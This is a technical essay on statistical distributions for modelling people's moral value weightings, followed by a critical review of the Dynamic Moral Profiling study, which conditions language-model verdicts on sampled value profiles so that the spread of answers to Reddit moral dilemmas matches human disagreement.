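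The European Social Survey measures the ten values by describing 21 people in a sentence or two each and asking respondents to rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. GESIS, a German social science institute, reports a correlation of 0.78 between conformity and security and −0.36 between conformity and self-direction. These figures evidently allow for measurement error, because the raw scores are less closely related. *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) found no correlation above 0.57 in the raw scores of 54,673 Europeans from the 2012 survey, though 98% of the correlations were positive, with an average of 0.27.

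None of this is evidence against the Dirichlet yet, because ratings, unlike weights, have no fixed total. Respondents can answer "very much like me" to nearly everything, which raises all the correlations. Schwartz attributes differences in people's average ratings to how they use the scale and corrects for them, arguing that behaviour is influenced by trade-offs between values. Borg and Bardi reply that some people may be more guided by values than others. In their data, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life. Whichever explanation is right, turning ratings into weights removes the differences in overall level and much of the positive correlation they produce.

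### How much the fixed total explains

A defender of the Dirichlet can also argue that weights adding up to 1 must show negative correlations, whatever people are like. The total never varies, so no weight can covary with it. Each weight's variance and its covariances with the other weights must therefore add up to zero. If ten weights have equal variance, their average correlation is −1/9, or about −0.11. Geologists have long faced the same difficulty, because a rock with a larger share of one mineral must have a smaller share of something else. Aitchison (1984), in *The Statistical Analysis of Geochemical Compositions*, calls it the "constant-sum or closure problem".

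This reply is right about the average but does not apply to particular pairs. Suppose half a population gives security and conformity 0.35 each and self-direction and stimulation 0.15 each, and the other half does the reverse. Everyone's weights add up to 1, yet security and conformity have a correlation of +1. The fixed total requires only that each value have a negative covariance with at least one other. A Dirichlet makes every covariance negative, and with these means it would give every pair a correlation of −1/3.

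Schwartz's data suggest that both the fixed total and the circle affect how values correlate. Israeli students answered two values questionnaires, and he correlated each value on one with every value on the other, after removing the effect of each student's average rating. The 90 correlations between different values average about −0.06, which is close to what the fixed total would produce once measurement error has pulled the correlations towards zero. But 37 of the 90 are positive, and the circle accounts for much of this variation around the average. Security and conformity correlate at 0.22 or 0.32, depending on which questionnaire measured which value, while security and self-direction correlate at −0.32 or −0.47. The sample was small and included only students, and removing an average is not quite the same as dividing by a total.

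A researcher with a larger survey could test the matter directly:

1. Ask respondents to divide 100 points among the values. Dividing ratings by their total is a poor substitute, because a rating of 6 need not mean twice the importance of a 3. With ten values rated from 1 to 6, it also caps any weight at 0.4.
2. Shuffle the weights for each value among the respondents, then rescale each artificial person's weights to add up to 1. The shuffling breaks any real link between values, so the correlations that remain come from the fixed total.
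3. Compare the real correlations with the shuffled ones. If they are about the same, the fixed total dominates and a Dirichlet may be good enough. If security and conformity are well above their shuffled figure, the link between them is real.

A researcher can also check the restriction on ratios by setting self-direction aside, rescaling the other nine weights to add up to 1, and testing whether they vary with the self-direction weight. They should not vary if the weights follow a Dirichlet. If Schwartz is right, conformity's share of the remainder should fall as self-direction rises, and stimulation's should grow.

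### Two camps

A population can also divide into groups with nobody in between. Suppose half of Tom's colleagues have the weighting (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for honesty, loyalty and care, and the other half have (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). The lie scores −0.39 for the first camp and +0.39 for the second, so half the staff would cover for him. The mean weighting is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), and the honesty weight has a variance of 0.09. The method of moments, applied to honesty, gives

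s = (0.4 × 0.6)/0.09 − 1 = 1.67.

The fitted parameters are (0.67, 0.33, 0.67). All are below 1, so the density rises towards the edges of the triangle.

| | Actual staff | Fitted Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of honesty weight | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Standard deviation of loyalty weight | 0 | 0.24 |
| Correlation of honesty and care | −1 | −0.67 |
| People with some weight below 0.05 | 0% | 60% |

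Everyone in the office agrees about loyalty, but the colleagues simulated from the Dirichlet disagree widely about it. About a quarter of them give loyalty a weight below 0.01, and only about 3% come within 0.05 of either camp's weights for both honesty and loyalty.

Tom's request would hardly reveal the problem, because 54% of the simulated colleagues would cover for him, close to the true figure of half. Suppose someone asks for a favour that scores +0.9 on loyalty and −0.1 on each of the other values. Anyone with a loyalty weight above 0.1 would agree, and that includes the entire staff. But in the fitted distribution, 52% would refuse. A researcher who validated the simulation only on questions that split the camps would miss this failure.

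Fitting a Dirichlet to the same data by maximum likelihood produces different errors. The fitted *s* is about 3.7, and the mean loyalty weight is 0.29, although every colleague gives loyalty exactly 0.2. The density has a single low peak at about (0.44, 0.12, 0.44), midway between the camps, where no colleague's weights lie.

Comparing the estimates of *s* from different values would reveal the poor fit here, since honesty gives 1.67 and loyalty, which has no variance, gives infinity. But the comparison would not reveal three equal camps at (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), (0.15, 0.7, 0.15) and (0.15, 0.15, 0.7), which have exactly the means, variances and correlations of a Dirichlet with an *s* of 2.3. Only the shape of the distribution differs, so to detect the camps a researcher has to plot the weightings or test how well the fitted density predicts the weightings of people left out of the fit.

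There is little evidence on how often moral weightings divide like this. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns from lowest to highest priority. Each column held a fixed number of statements, with eight in the top one. A factor analysis, which looks for people with similar orderings, found three viewpoints, defined by 22, 8 and 5 of the participants. The largest group's was "Empathic Protection"; the others centred on civic decency and on liberty with accountability. The sample is small, and a factor analysis can find separate viewpoints even when people's views vary continuously. The result makes a single cluster less plausible, but it does not show gaps between camps.

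### Other distributions and what they cost

Several alternatives relax the Dirichlet's restrictions. The table compares them for ten values, assuming the mixture has three camps and the tree splits in two at every branch.

| Description of the population | Parameters | Values that rise together | Separate camps | Updating from citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | 10 | No | Poorly | Add the counts |
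| Logistic-normal | 54 | Yes | Poorly | By approximation |
| Mixture of Dirichlets | 32 | Yes, if camps differ | Yes | Add the counts within each camp |
| Dirichlet tree | 18 | Yes, within a branch | Poorly | Add the counts at each split |
| Resampled respondents | None | Yes | Yes | Reweight the respondents |

Aitchison developed **logistic-normal distributions** for data made up of proportions. To draw a weighting, software assigns 0 to one reference value and draws numbers for the other values from a multivariate normal distribution. It then exponentiates all the numbers, including the 0, and divides each result by the total. The normal distribution has a separate covariance for each pair of drawn numbers, so security and conformity can rise together while both fall as self-direction rises.

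In *A Correlated Topic Model of Science*, Blei and Lafferty (2007) replaced the Dirichlet with a logistic normal in a topic model that Blei had helped create. An article about genetics is more likely than average to discuss disease and less likely to discuss X-ray astronomy, and a Dirichlet cannot represent the positive link between genetics and disease. They fitted both versions to 1,452 articles published in *Science* in 1960. The logistic-normal version predicted left-out articles better at every number of topics they tried. It performed best with close to 90 topics, compared with about 30 for the Dirichlet version. When predictions were based on only a few words of an article, the new version cut the effective number of equally likely next words by nearly 200, or roughly 10%, because it could use words on one topic to predict words on related topics. A model of values with the same ability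 could use one appeal to security to predict an appeal to conformity.

The drawbacks of the logistic normal are mostly computational. A researcher can no longer update the distribution by adding citation counts to its parameters, and Blei and Lafferty had to use an approximation that is fast but may be biased. The researcher also usually has to find the mean weighting by simulation, because it differs from the means of the underlying normal distribution. The model has 54 parameters, so a survey of a hundred people would give poor estimates of many of the covariances.

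Camps remain a problem for the logistic-normal distribution. One that matches the means and variances of the log-ratios in Tom's divided office does much better on loyalty, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, but it places 28% of the staff in the middle, with honesty and care weights within a factor of two of each other. In the actual office, each person's two weights differ by a factor of seven.

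**Mixtures of Dirichlets.** A mixture picks a camp at random, in proportion to its size, and then draws a weighting from that camp's Dirichlet. Two equal camps centred on (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), each with an *s* of 100, reproduce the office closely, with a standard deviation of 0.04 for the loyalty weight. Mixtures can also represent linked values. If one camp gives high weight to both security and conformity and another gives low weight to both, the two values are positively correlated across the population, although they are still negatively correlated within each camp.

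The researcher has to decide how many camps there are. The likelihood may have several peaks, so fits from different starting points can differ. A mixture may also fit two camps to what is really one lopsided cluster. Small camps are especially hard to estimate. With ten values, for example, ten parameters would have to be estimated from the five people in Zheng and colleagues' smallest group.

A **Dirichlet tree** divides the weight in stages, with a separate Dirichlet at each stage. Suppose it first splits a person's weight between a traditional branch, holding security and conformity, and an open branch, holding self-direction and stimulation. If people differ widely at this split, with parameters (2, 2), but divide each branch fairly evenly, with parameters (20, 20), the correlation is +0.74 between security and conformity and −0.87 between security and self-direction. In 1969 Connor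 and Mosimann published a version that splits off one value at a time.

Choosing a tree means assuming which values belong together, and a different tree gives a different distribution. Schwartz's circle does not fit neatly into a tree, because every value has neighbours on both sides and the first split must separate some of them. Hedonism, for instance, shares elements with both stimulation and achievement. For Tom's divided office, a tree could keep loyalty's weight near 0.2 at the first split. The second split, between honesty and care, would then need parameters of about 0.39 each, which concentrate people near the extremes rather than at the two camps.

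Sampling directly from the weightings of real survey respondents preserves links between values, separate camps and weights of exactly zero. The European Social Survey's data are free to download and cover tens of thousands of respondents, so there is little need to generate artificial weightings.

Resampling also copies the survey's measurement error. The survey has only two questions for most values, and GESIS reports reliabilities from 0.40 for tradition to 0.72 for achievement across all countries. A reliability of 0.40 is usually taken to mean that 60% of the variance in the scores is noise, in which case the simulated people would disagree more than the real ones do. This may overstate the noise, since Schwartz chose questions to cover different aspects of each value, which lowers the measured reliability. When Israeli students answered a version of the questionnaire twice, two weeks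 apart, the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.88.

Davidov and colleagues found that average scores are comparable only within certain subsets of the 20 countries they studied, so a pooled European sample would mix differences in values with differences in how people answer the questions. Resampling also requires a measured weighting for every person. If a study records only a sentence or two of explanation from each participant, most people will have mentioned just one or two values, and using those mentions as weightings would give every other value zero weight. The researcher then has to assume a distribution for people's actual weightings.

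## Dynamic Moral Profiling: answers conditioned on sampled human values

Comments on an internet forum are evidence of this thin kind, because a commenter usually gives a verdict and a sentence or two of reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynamic Moral Profiling, a method built on such comments. The method counts the values that people mention, uses a Dirichlet distribution to turn the counts into value profiles, and gives a language model a different profile for each answer. This brought the spread of the model's verdicts on everyday dilemmas much closer to the spread of human verdicts. The paper first appeared in July 2025, and a revised version appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

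### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

The dilemmas come from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum with over 22 million members, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, along with 684,360 direct replies. They kept only the replies that said "Not the Asshole" or "You're the Asshole" (98.6% of them) and relabelled these verdicts "acceptable" and "unacceptable".

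The original posts would make a poor test because models train on a great deal of Reddit text and may have memorized how a thread turned out. Their verdicts also tend to favor the narrator. The divergence between the models' and commenters' verdict distributions (0 means identical) was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the narrator, and above 0.35 when more than 90% condemned the narrator.

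Russo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell each post without the forum's vocabulary and framing. The two divergences then became 0.12 and 0.14. In one retelling, a 16-year-old cashier breaks a receipt rule she did not know existed. Her older sister, who supervises her, reports her without giving the warnings that the shop's procedure requires, and the family takes the cashier's side.

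GPT-4o-mini also checked each retelling three times for signs that it came from the forum. The 7.2% that passed every check make up the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The filter makes memorised verdicts less likely, but it selects the dilemmas that least resemble the forum's usual ones.

To test whether the retellings kept the meaning, the researchers recruited 100 people and randomly assigned them to read either original posts or retellings. Both groups answered multiple-choice questions about who the narrator was, what the dispute concerned and which action was at issue. Depending on the question, 86% to 92% of the people who read retellings chose the answer most common among readers of the originals.

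This is good evidence that the plots survived, but the participants did not judge the dilemmas. People judged the original posts and the models judged the retellings, so some of the difference between their verdicts may come from the rewriting. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that retelling a story can change a model's verdict, and that these changes were concentrated in borderline cases, where Russo and colleagues measured the largest gaps. The prompt is also ambiguous because it asks about the behaviour of "the main actor". Commenters judge the person who wrote the post, but a model reading about the cashier and the supervisor could reasonably take either sister to be the main actor.

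### The gap in verdicts

For each dilemma, the researchers asked a model for a verdict as many times as there were human judgments. They then measured the gap between the share of commenters who answered "acceptable" and the share of the model's verdicts that were "acceptable". If 60% of commenters find an action acceptable and the model answers "acceptable" every time, the gap is 40 percentage points. The main result is the average gap across all dilemmas.

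They also sorted the dilemmas into five bands by consensus, the share of commenters on the larger side, which runs from 50% to 100%. Each band contains 323 or 324 dilemmas, so divided cases count as much as clear-cut ones in the overall average.

Two crude baselines help in interpreting the scores, assuming the dilemmas are spread evenly within each band. A model that always gave the human majority's answer would have an average gap of 25 points, with a gap of about 5 where people agree most and 45 where they are most divided. A model that split its answers in half on every dilemma would also average 25 points, but its gap would be about 45 where people agree most and 5 where they are most divided.

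The table gives the average gaps in percentage points at sampling temperatures of 0 and 1.

| Source of the answers | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Council of models | 29 | 22 |
| o1 | 29 | 23 |
| o3-mini | 30 | 24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34 | 25 |
| Personas with inferred traits | 33 | 27 |
| Personas with sampled age and gender | 34 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41 | 29 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34 | 29 |
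| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38 | 33 |
| Llama 3, Mistral Large, Qwen 1.5 and DBRX | 34–38 | 31–34 |

Only the council and two of OpenAI's reasoning models did better than the crude rules. Raising the temperature improved every source by 3 to 12 points, but most of the gap remained.

The researchers used personas to test whether the mismatch came from demographics. In one version, each prompt gave the model an age and gender drawn from those that forum users had reported. In the other, the researchers inferred age, gender and political leaning from the other Reddit communities each commenter had posted in. Neither version did as well as GPT-4o-mini without a persona. For the council, every model answered, and then one model's answer was chosen at random. The council had the smallest gap, presumably because models differ somewhat in their leanings.

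In the most divided fifth of the dilemmas, the gap was 31 points for the council and about 34 for the GPT models. Even the better models often settled on one verdict for these dilemmas, and Russo and colleagues noted in the 2025 version that it was usually "acceptable". It is unclear whether the commenters leaned the same way. In the 2025 version, 63% of comments favoured the narrator and 27% did not, but the 2026 version reverses these figures. They add up to 90%, although the dataset has only two verdicts.

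### The gap in values

To compare the reasons behind the verdicts, the researchers ran every human and model rationale through Value Kaleidoscope, a language model that Sorensen and colleagues had trained to identify the values at stake in a text. It produced 3,783 different expressions of values, many as specific as the emotional well-being of a particular person. Software grouped expressions with similar meanings into 73 clusters, and GPT-4o-mini labelled and tidied them. Five student assistants then merged and corrected the clusters, and four arrived at the same set of 60 values.

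The automatic clusters were not well separated. Their silhouette score, which is near 1 for distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones, was only 0.09. Even after the human review, the list includes both "welfare" and "well-being" and has separate entries for care, compassion, consideration and thoughtfulness. The published list has only 59 entries and omits honesty, one of the ten most common values in both people's and models' rationales.

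Nine of the ten most common values are the same for people and for models, but models rely on them much more heavily.

| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Compassion | 6.6% | 4.5% |
| All of the group's own top ten | 81.6% | 35.2% |

The top-ten shares depend on how finely the list divides values, since merging near-synonyms would raise the shares for both people and models. But the same list applies to both, so its level of detail alone cannot easily explain such a large difference. Models may also tend to write words like "autonomy" where a person would describe the situation, and counting values cannot distinguish that tendency from a narrower moral outlook.

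Russo and colleagues also measured how varied the values were within each dilemma, using entropy on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means every mention is of the same value, and higher scores mean the mentions are spread over more values. People averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. If a score of 1 means an even spread over all 60 values, these scores are equivalent to about ten and about seven equally common values. The difference was largest on divided dilemmas.

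Newer models show a similar pattern when everyone chooses from a fixed list, which removes most of the effect of wording. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had people and models judge 500 short scenarios and, for some of them, select the moral principles that supported their verdicts. For everyday wrongs there were ten principles, including honesty and gratitude. The overlap between two sets of chosen principles was the number in both sets divided by the number in either. It averaged 0.687 between Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and 0.420 between human annotators. Between people and models it was only 0.350, although these three models matched the human majority's verdict in about 88% of all the scenarios. The study had just five annotators, and it measured how similar the models' reasons are, which is related to but different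 from how many values each model uses.

Models seem able to identify more moral considerations than they usually mention. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to list what a good analysis of a dilemma should consider, as philosophers had done for an earlier benchmark. Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did this for 100 dilemmas. Considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by 2.26 to 1. When models of the same kinds simply discussed a dilemma, they covered roughly 60% to 75% of the philosophers' list. The narrow range of values in ordinary answers may therefore reflect what models mention rather than what they can identify. If so, a prompt that names other values should be able to widen that range.

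### From value counts to a prompt

Dynamic Moral Profiling supplies those other values. It works in five steps:

1. **Count the values.** The researchers calculate how often each of the 60 values appears across all the human rationales. Rescaled to sum to 1, these frequencies serve as the mean weighting, *m*.
2. **Draw a mixture for each topic.** Each dilemma belongs to a topic, and each topic gets its own mixture of values from a Dirichlet with mean *m* and a total concentration, *s*, of 10. The paper calls this concentration alpha. Autonomy makes up 5.5% of people's mentions, so its parameter is 10 × 0.055, or 0.55.
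3. **Sample profiles.** For a dilemma with 32 human judgments, software samples 32 profiles from the topic's mixture by multinomial draws.
4. **Keep the top values.** Each profile keeps only its most prominent values, for example the top three, with their weights rescaled to sum to 1.
5. **Ask the model.** Each profile goes into a separate prompt with the dilemma, and the model gives a verdict and a short rationale.

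Suppose Tom's request were one of the dilemmas and each profile came from ten draws (Russo and colleagues do not say how many they used). One profile might contain honesty four times, loyalty three times, care twice and punctuality once. Keeping the top three and rescaling gives weights of 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. With the scores from the earlier example, the lie's total is −0.04, so a model that followed the weights exactly would refuse. Another profile might contain loyalty five times, honesty three times and care twice. The total is then +0.16, so the model would cover for Tom. In the real procedure, the model is not given scores and has to work out for itself how the lie bears on each value.

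The prompt tells the model that it has a personal moral profile and that its judgment should be "guided entirely by this profile". It describes the profile as 60 values, each with a score between 0 and 1. The paper's description of the method, however, gives the top three values as its example. These descriptions are compatible if the other 57 values receive zeros, but the paper does not say so. Anyone reproducing the study would have to guess, and a model might well respond differently to three weights than to sixty.

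Shortening a profile may be sensible in itself. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) compared prompts containing a person's full value profile with prompts listing only a few values to emphasise or play down. The shorter prompts increased the rank correlation between the person's values and those in the model's answer by 0.08. But the researchers selected values that were relevant to the question, whereas Dynamic Moral Profiling selects the values with the largest weights in a sample from a whole topic. A profile led by punctuality and privacy would help somewhat with Tom's dilemma but very little with a quarrel over a wedding guest list.

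The profiles contain values but no verdicts. Russo and colleagues point out that a model could keep its original judgment and merely use the values to justify it. The verdicts can therefore improve only if the model's judgments change in response to the values.

### What the profiles changed

The table compares the answers with profiles to the baselines. For the gaps in verdicts, the baseline is the council of models.

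| Measure | Baseline | With profiles | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in verdicts, all dilemmas | 22 points | 8 points | |
| Gap in verdicts, most divided fifth | 31 points | 5 points | |
| Gap in verdicts, 300 new dilemmas | 24 points | 11 points | |
| Share of mentions in models' top ten values | 81.6% | 51.3% | 35.2% |
| Entropy of values | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Entropy of values, 300 new dilemmas | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

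The fall from 22 to 8 points is the most important result, and it is hard to explain by indiscriminate variety. A model that split its answers evenly on every dilemma would have a gap of only about 5 points on the most divided fifth, but its average over all the dilemmas would be 25. The five bands are the same size, so an average of 8 overall and 5 on the most divided fifth implies an average of almost 9 on the other four, compared with about 20 for the council. The answers with profiles must therefore have varied a good deal on divided dilemmas and much less on clear ones.

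The geometry of weightings suggests why that could happen. If someone steals sweets from a toddler, honesty, care and fairness all count against the theft, so every weighting in the simplex leads to the same verdict, whereas the verdict on Tom's lie depends on the weighting. The same profiles can therefore produce near-unanimity on one dilemma and a split on another, even though they contain no information about which dilemmas are controversial.

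The figure of 5 points on divided dilemmas is harder to accept, because it is smaller than chance alone should allow. Suppose commenters split evenly on a dilemma, and a model's probability of answering "acceptable" exactly matches theirs. If the model gives 32 independent answers, its share will still miss theirs by 7 points on average. Reducing that average to 5 would require about 64 answers per dilemma, twice the dataset's average number of judgments. Russo and colleagues may have combined answers from several runs before measuring the gap, which would reduce this chance error, but they do not describe doing so. The 5 points should therefore not be taken as a precise estimate, although the reported improvement on divided dilemmas is so large that a correction of a few points would leave most of it intact.

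The increase in the variety of values is weaker evidence than the change in verdicts. The prompt names particular values and tells the model to base its judgment on them, so a rationale that repeats those names adds to the variety even if the values did not influence the judgment. Perhaps surprisingly, given such direct instructions, the models' top ten values still accounted for half of all mentions.

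The main experiment's result could have been partly circular, because the frequencies in step 1 came partly from comments on the same dilemmas that the researchers used as a test. The 300 new dilemmas, from the same forum, address this concern because they had played no part in constructing the list of values. The gap narrowed by 13 points on them, compared with 14 in the main experiment, so most of the benefit carried over. The variety of values improved less, closing about three eighths of the distance to people's entropy instead of just over half.

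Profiles based on moral foundations theory did not improve on the existing baselines. This theory, widely used in psychology, explains moral judgment with six broad concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. Russo and colleagues built two versions of these profiles and sampled both by the same procedure as before. For one, GPT-4 assigned each of the 60 values to a foundation. For the other, they used a dictionary of more than 3,000 words, each rated for how likely it is to express each foundation.

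They conclude that specific values guide a model better than broad categories. That is plausible, because "respect for time" or "parental responsibility" describes what is at stake in a family quarrel more precisely than "authority" does. The 60 values also include comfort, convenience and privacy, which people can use to justify behaviour that would mostly be wrong by the standards of the six foundations. This difference may matter as much as how specific the values are. Whatever the reason, the failure of the foundations shows that a model given varied moral weights does not automatically reproduce human disagreement.

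The comparison lacks some important controls. The paper does not name the model that received the profiles, so it is hard to separate the effect of the profiles from the choice of model. The researchers also did not test profiles made of values picked at random from the list of 60, which would show how much the human frequencies contribute. They chose the concentration of 10 because it gave the smallest gap among five settings, apparently on the same dilemmas they used for the main results.

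The evaluation also omits a much simpler method, asking the model how people would divide. *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (Dillion, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of predicting how 727 Americans had rated the morality of 144 scenarios. Asking for a rating 500 times was consistently among the worst. Asking GPT-5 once for the percentage of people who would choose each rating was among the best for that model, although Qwen 3 32B gave usable percentages for only 81 of the scenarios. Dynamic Moral Profiling was compared with repeated answers, so it beat a method that this study found to be weak. It does, however, produce individual answers with reasons attached, which a forecast of percentages does not.

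### One reply instead of thirty-two

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually reads one reply, so each person may get a one-sided answer even when the answers as a whole are well balanced. If the model has drawn a profile led by loyalty, that person sees the case for loyalty and never learns that another draw would have led to the opposite advice. Russo and colleagues acknowledged in the 2025 version that their evaluation assumed repeated questions, and they suggested combining several perspectives in a single reply.

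The 2026 version tests that idea by having the model merge several sampled profiles into one rationale, meant to reflect the range of reasonable views. This changes the aim from distributional pluralism to Overton pluralism, which is named after the Overton window. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes that window as the range of ideas that the mainstream considers acceptable. A merged answer no longer shows what share of people would give each verdict.

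The researchers recruited 100 people and showed each five dilemmas. For each dilemma, participants compared a merged answer with a baseline answer, in random order and without labels, and rated both from 1 to 7.

| | Baseline | Merged answer | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects several reasonable perspectives | 4.11 | 4.46 | < 0.001 |
| Useful for making a moral judgment | 4.92 | 5.02 | 0.081 |
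| Easy to understand | 5.18 | 5.24 | 0.19 |
| Respectful | 5.31 | 5.34 | 0.42 |
| Consistent with basic ethical standards | 5.44 | 5.47 | 0.38 |
| Preferred overall | 48.4% | 51.6% | 0.032 |

Participants noticed the additional perspectives, but the increase of 0.35 is modest and leaves the merged answers less than half a point above the middle of the scale. The answers showed no sign of becoming harder to follow, which can easily happen when an answer argues several sides.

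The result for overall preference does not hold up. With 100 participants making five comparisons each, there were about 500 choices, and 51.6% of 500 is 258. If participants chose at random, a split at least as uneven as 258 to 242 would occur about half the time, so the binomial p-value is about 0.50, not 0.032. To reach 0.032, about 55% of the 500 choices would have to favour the merged answers, or the study would need roughly 4,500 choices split in the same proportions. The main text attributes the p-value to a Wilcoxon test, but the appendix describes a binomial test for preferences. On these figures, participants found the merged answers slightly more pluralistic but showed no clear preference for them.

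It is also unclear how much the sampled profiles contributed to the higher rating for pluralism. The study did not test a plain instruction to present several reasonable points of view, which might have raised the rating as much. Because a merged answer discards the proportions, sampling could help mainly by improving the selection of values to discuss.

### The limits of one forum

All ten models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and no replication of Dynamic Moral Profiling on newer ones seems to have appeared by December 2026. Newer models might follow a profile more faithfully, or their default answers might be harder to shift, and the existing results don't show which. The study by Machidon and colleagues supports the finding that models give less varied reasons than people do, but it does not test Dynamic Moral Profiling. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization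 Properties* (October 2026) notes that many papers measure the mismatch between models' answers and a population's, but few try to correct it.

The forum's dilemmas are fairly ordinary. Nautilus, reporting on a separate study of the forum, lists family as the most frequent concern, at 21%, followed by the workplace at 8.4% and weddings at 4.2%. A representative sample of 510 Americans reported similar dilemmas, according to the study's abstract, as quoted in the MetaFilter post *Uniquely positioned to shed light everyday moral dilemmas*. So the forum's subject matter is not peculiar to Reddit, though the 7% of posts that remained after filtering may differ.

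The people who judge those dilemmas are a more serious limitation. They write in English, choose which threads to answer and are comfortable giving strangers blunt verdicts in public. Russo and colleagues caution that the values and judgments probably reflect Western, Anglo-American norms. The 300 new dilemmas don't address this because they came from the same community. Applying the method to another population would require new rationales and probably a new list of values. All the posts also ask explicitly for a moral verdict, so the study provides little evidence about requests that raise a moral question implicitly, such as one for help writing Tom's message to the manager.

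Even for this community, the method measures how often people mention a value, which may differ from how much weight they give it. A commenter who thinks lying is obviously wrong may write only about how the lie would affect the manager, without mentioning honesty. These frequencies are a reasonable way to choose what a simulated commenter should talk about, but using them as value weightings assumes that people mention values in proportion to how much those values influence their decisions.

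## Where the variation in Dynamic Moral Profiling comes from

Dynamic Moral Profiling first draws a mixture of values for each topic from a Dirichlet distribution, then builds each answer's profile from multinomial draws. The total concentration, *s*, controls how much variation the first step adds, and the number of values drawn for each profile controls how much the second adds. Russo and colleagues tested several settings of *s*, but they do not give the number of draws, and their description of the first step fits more than one procedure.

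### The test of concentration

The 2026 version of the study reports results for five settings of *s*, each repeated with ten random seeds. In the table, the gaps in verdicts come from the study, and the last two columns are calculated from the Dirichlet formulas.

| *s* | Reported gap in verdicts, with 95% interval (points) | Standard deviation of autonomy's weight (points) | Effective number of values in a topic |
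|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.2 ± 0.7 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 13.7 ± 0.4 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 8.0 ± 0.2 | 7 | 9 |
| 20 | 11.6 ± 0.3 | 5 | 15 |
| 50 | 14.2 ± 0.4 | 3 | 24 |

Autonomy makes up 5.5% of people's mentions, more than any other value. At an *s* of 10, the variance of its weight in a topic is 0.055 × 0.945/11, so the standard deviation is about 7 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. The last column is the reciprocal of the expected sum of squared weights. Calculating it requires the frequencies of all 60 values, but the study gives only the ten most common, which account for 35.2% of mentions. The calculation treats the other 50 as equally common, at about 1.3% each. If they aren't, the true figures are somewhat lower.

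Every setting of *s* gave a smaller gap than the council of models' 22 points, with improvements ranging from about 4 to 14 points. The interval for an *s* of 10 lies well below all the others, so sampling luck does not explain its lead. Only the intervals for 5 and 50 overlap. Russo and colleagues explain that a very small *s* makes the sampling noisy, and a very large one makes the method less sensitive to the topic.

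In the July 2025 version, Russo and colleagues already used an *s* of 10 and reported the same 8-point gap, but they did not mention testing other settings. They may have tried several, or 10 may have been a lucky first choice.

Fifty runs over the full dataset would take about 2.6 million answers. The experiments cost $1,257 in total, which would be less than a twentieth of a cent per answer. This suggests that either the model that received the profiles was small and cheap, or the test used only some of the dilemmas.

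### A random draw or an estimate

The formula that Russo and colleagues give for each topic describes a random draw from a Dirichlet with mean *m* and concentration *s*, and the draw does not use the topic's comments. However, they write that they "fit a topic-specific distribution", which suggests that they estimate it from those comments.

If the formula is the whole procedure, software generates each topic's mixture from the overall frequencies alone. Dilemmas about weddings and dilemmas about work would get different mixtures, but swapping those mixtures would make no difference on average. The mixtures would also be erratic. At an *s* of 10, autonomy would get less than 1% of the weight in about 29% of topics, and each of the less common values would have a 58% chance of getting less than a thousandth of the weight. Relative to the human average, a typical draw would shift about 65%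 of the weight from some values to others.

An estimate would normally start from the same Dirichlet and add the topic's counts to its parameters, the rule proved in StatProofBook's *Posterior distribution for multinomial observations*. The expected weight of value k in the topic would then be

(s m_k + c_k)/(s + C),

where c_k is the number of times the topic's comments mention value k, and C is the topic's total number of mentions. The study does not say how many topics there are. If there were 20 of equal size, and each comment mentioned one value, C would be about 2,600. Suppose autonomy made up 8% of the mentions in one of them. Its expected weight would be 8.00% at an *s* of 1 and 7.95% at an *s* of 50.

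A change that small could not plausibly move the gap from 18 points to 8 and back up to 14. An *s* of 50 would count as much as a topic's own comments only if there were about a thousand topics, with fewer than two dilemmas in each. The large effect of *s* makes it very unlikely that the researchers simply added the raw counts. They probably either drew the mixtures at random, as the formula indicates, or took a step they did not describe.

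Random draws do not explain the results easily either. At an *s* of 50, the topics' mixtures would be much closer to people's actual frequencies than at an *s* of 10, yet the gap is 6 points larger. Random departures from the human frequencies would have to bring the verdicts closer to human ones. This could happen if profiles dominated by a few values help the model. Profiles are more concentrated at an *s* of 10, where two mentions in the same profile are of the same value about one time in nine, compared with one time in 24 at an *s* of 50. The test cannot separate this effect from any benefit of fitting the profile to the topic.

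The runs also agree surprisingly closely. An interval of ±0.2 over ten seeds implies that individual runs differed by only about 0.3 points. If each run drew new mixtures for the topics, then replacing most of the weight in every topic hardly affected the result, perhaps because good and bad draws cancelled out over many topics. Or the researchers may have drawn the mixtures once and changed only the later sampling between runs.

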